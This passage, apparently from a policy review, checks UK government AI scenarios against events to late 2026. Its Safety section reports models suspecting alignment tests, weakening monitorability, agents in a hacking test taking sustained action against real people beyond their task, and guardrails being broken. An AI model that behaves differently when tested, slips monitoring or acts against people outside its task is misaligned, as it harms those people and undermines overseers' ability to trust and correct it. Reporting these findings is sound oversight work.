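Chip supply is still as concentrated in Taiwan as it was in 2023, but no war has cut it off, and GO-Science reports that the performance of leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every 10 months since 2020. In the 2023 scenarios, scarcity holds AI developers back, but by late 2026 they could outbid phone makers for chips, and other industries went short. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cited an estimate by the market researcher IDC that AI orders and supply agreements accounted for about half of available memory capacity.

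### Safety

In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, evaluators in 2030 fear that a system can tell when they are testing it. Real evaluators already had this problem in 2026, when AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model might suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the figure isn't evidence of deception, but it does make good behaviour in such tests less reassuring.

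One alternative is to monitor models while people are using them. Developers often have a second AI model read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it plans, and step in before the agent causes harm. This works only if the actions and reasoning reveal what the agent is trying to do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

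In 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access for a test of their hacking skills, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of the task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The incident resembles the accidents that GO-Science imagined for the late 2020s in its Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, but it happened earlier and under expert supervision.

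Guardrails have improved since 2023, though unevenly. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the second model's guardrails for certain kinds of harmful request. But AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

Some evidence also supports GO-Science's concern about biological weapons. In an AISI study, people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Carrying out such a procedure in a laboratory is still much harder than writing it.

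These findings matter for the 2026 set because three of its five scenarios score 4 or 5 for security. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, models are harder to manipulate because they understand their situation better, and developers can partly verify their reasoning. AISI's results suggest that this understanding might also make models harder to test. GO-Science explores hidden bad behaviour in Take-Off, but does not mention in the more favourable scenarios that this understanding could cause problems there too. It is unclear whether safety research can catch up by 2030.

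### Use and jobs

Personal use of AI grew much faster than the 2023 evidence suggested. In May 2023, half of adults told the Office for National Statistics that they did not use AI. Visits to the ChatGPT website fell for three months in a row that summer, and GO-Science thought that growth in the number of people trying AI for fun appeared to be slowing. By October 2025, ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users worldwide. AISI found that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. In 2023, GO-Science had included a "wildcard" in which people met their social needs through AI and became less sociable. Many people already use AI in this way, but the AISI finding does not show that they have become less sociable.

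Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The share of UK firms using it more than doubled after late 2023 but was still about a quarter in 2026, according to official figures that GO-Science cites.

If the share of firms using AI doubled again at that pace, it would reach half before 2030, as Augmented Growth assumes. But a firm counts as a user even if only a few of its staff write emails with a chatbot. The scenarios with large economic effects depend on firms reorganising their work around AI, which the adoption figure doesn't measure. AI Disappoints was partly right about business, but in that scenario firms hold back because the technology is poor. In 2026 most firms still did not use AI, even though it was far better than the scenario assumed.

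People have also begun to trust AI with more consequential work. AISI studied more than 1,000 public connections that let AI agents use outside tools. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing number of the finance connections let agents act on their own, for instance by transferring assets.

The effect on jobs is much less certain. GO-Science's 2023 evidence was mostly estimates and company plans. In 2026 it could cite hiring data, which showed a sharper slowdown for junior jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, but it found little robust evidence that AI was the cause. An employer might cut junior posts because of AI or because sales are weak, and the hiring figures would look the same either way.

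Some of GO-Science's other evidence is mixed. About 70% of UK jobs are exposed to AI, but exposure includes work that AI would make easier as well as work it would take over. In one sample of conversations with the programming tool Claude Code, the AI did the task in 79% and helped a person do it in 21%. Yet UK job advertisements for AI skills rose by around 200% in a year. This evidence is not enough to choose between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The large job losses in Transformation Economy do not begin until 2029, so a stable labour market in 2026 would not be evidence against it.

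### Geopolitics

The 2023 scenarios were pessimistic about international cooperation, and events have mostly borne this out. GO-Science wrote the full report soon after 28 countries had endorsed the Bletchley declaration. The next big test was the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the joint statement and only the United States and the UK refused.

This was awkward for GO-Science, which had recommended stronger international collaboration whichever future unfolded. The UK had already declined to sign when the full advice became public in April 2025.

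The 2023 description of global conflict has also dated. GO-Science wrote then that most current conflict was within countries rather than between them, but in 2026 it described global tensions as the highest since the aftermath of the Second World War.

The US-China talks of 2026 make it harder to judge which assumptions have held. In September the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions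 made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

Cooperation of this sort doesn't fit neatly into either set. Augmented Growth comes closest, but in that scenario the UK and its allies agree on the standards. In 2026 the two main rivals, the US and China, were talking directly, without the UK. A private understanding between them might reduce the danger of an arms race but still leave the UK with no say in the rules.

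### The turning points of 2025

GO-Science's 2023 scenarios include 15 turning points set in 2025. GO-Science invented them to make the stories coherent, so they cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can. Comparing them with what happened that year still shows which of the scenarios' chains of cause and effect were realistic.

| Scenario | Turning point | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts chips from a key manufacturer | No |
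| | Open source researchers concentrate on systems that need less computing power | Partly: DeepSeek did, but it was a well-funded company |
| | Hostile groups follow open source work and are ready to use it | Partly: hostile states used AI, including the leading companies' products |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Scarce data centres raise prices and push developers towards narrow AI | No: AI became cheaper to use and general models stayed in front |
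| | Specialised products earn more than general ones | Probably not: general models kept winning business customers |
| | Inflation lasts and firms replace workers with AI | Partly: UK inflation stayed above target, but there was little firm evidence of replacement |
| AI "Wild West" | Criminal add-ons for open models appear on the dark web | Partly: AI-assisted crime grew, but not only through open models |
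| | New online platforms are slow to moderate content | Too vague to judge |
| | Authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI abroad | Yes |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new architecture ends fears about the limits of scaling | Partly: a new way of training did much the same job |
| | Firms that use AI to help staff outperform those that cut jobs | Not shown |
| | Competition between laboratories speeds up progress | Yes |
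| | A medical breakthrough wins the public over | No |
| AI Disappoints | Delayed products cause an "AI bust" | No: funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% |
| | The media ridicule AI companies and investors leave | No: people talked of a bubble, but investors stayed |

The two assumptions that have clearly held come from very different scenarios, AI "Wild West" and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. In 2025 there were both cheap Chinese models and a race between American laboratories, which supports GO-Science's claim that the future would mix its scenarios.

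Several assumptions were roughly right about an effect but wrong about its cause. GO-Science expected a chip shortage to lead to more efficient AI. DeepSeek did build more efficient AI with limited hardware, but the limits had more to do with American export controls than with any war. GO-Science also expected a new architecture to revive progress. Developers instead trained existing designs to work through a problem before answering, and let them use more computing power to do it.

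AI misuse has also differed from the 2023 scenarios, in which the worst attackers rely heavily on open source systems that nobody can withdraw after release. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its own product in a Chinese espionage campaign, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. Controlled access lets a company close an attacker's account, but it did not prevent this campaign.

The AI Disappoints scenario has held up worst. Neither of its turning points occurred, and investment rose sharply instead of falling. A crash could still come later, as it does in 2028 in both slow scenarios of the 2026 set.

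### Sorting the assumptions

The table covers the main assumptions in both sets. "Overtaken" means that events have already gone beyond an assumption or contradicted it.

| Verdict | Assumption | Set | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Frontier models keep improving | Both | Progress was faster than expected |
| Held | A few companies stay at or near the frontier | Both | The three leaders named in 2023 still lead |
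| Held | Testing and safety work struggle to keep up with capability | Both | Models often suspect a test, and monitoring is getting harder |
| Partly held | Open developers lack the money to keep up | 2023 | True of small ones, but rich Chinese firms are about three months behind |
| Partly held | Chip supply is a serious weak point | Both | Still concentrated in Taiwan, but AI developers have kept growing |
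| Partly held | Countries cooperate poorly on AI | Four of five 2023 scenarios | The UK and US refused to sign in Paris, but the US and China began talks |
| Partly held | Slow progress leaves AI weak at new insights and open-ended work | 2026 | Already wrong for mathematics, still reasonable for much other work |
| Overtaken | The best AI might be limited to "call and response" | 2023 | Models work for many hours without help |
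| Overtaken | High-quality text might run out as early as 2026 | 2023 | Estimates have moved towards 2030, and training now relies less on such text |
| Overtaken | The length of task AI can do doubles about every seven months | 2026 | About every 3.6 months |
| Not yet decidable | AI causes mass unemployment | One 2023 and two 2026 scenarios | Junior hiring has slowed, but the cause is unclear |
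| Not yet decidable | AI improves itself with little human help | High end of both scales | AI speeds up research but has not replaced researchers |
| Not yet decidable | Safety research catches up by 2030 | Augmented Growth | Guardrails are stronger, but models are harder to monitor |

A scenario can still be useful after one of its assumptions has dated, because officials mainly need the problem it presents. No war has cut off the chip supply, and volunteers have not overtaken the big laboratories, but a department still has to know what it would do if anyone could download an agent able to attack a hospital. Officials can keep that part of Unpredictable Advanced AI and make the agent's developer a rich Chinese company instead of volunteers. They may then reach a different answer, because they would have a particular company and government to negotiate with.

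Much of the AI Disappoints scenario can remain plausible in the same way. The technology it describes is obsolete, but a minister relying on AI to raise productivity could still be let down if three-quarters of firms don't use it.

A dated assumption does more damage when it sets the limits of what a plan is tested against. A team that uses AI Disappoints as its cautious case is preparing for weaker technology than its own staff can already buy. A plan that only works if AI needs constant supervision would pass that test and fail in practice. The team should raise the scenario's level of AI capability and keep its reluctant investors, poor data and shortage of skills. Slow Burn and Open Frontier already need the same change for mathematics, and will probably need it soon for software.
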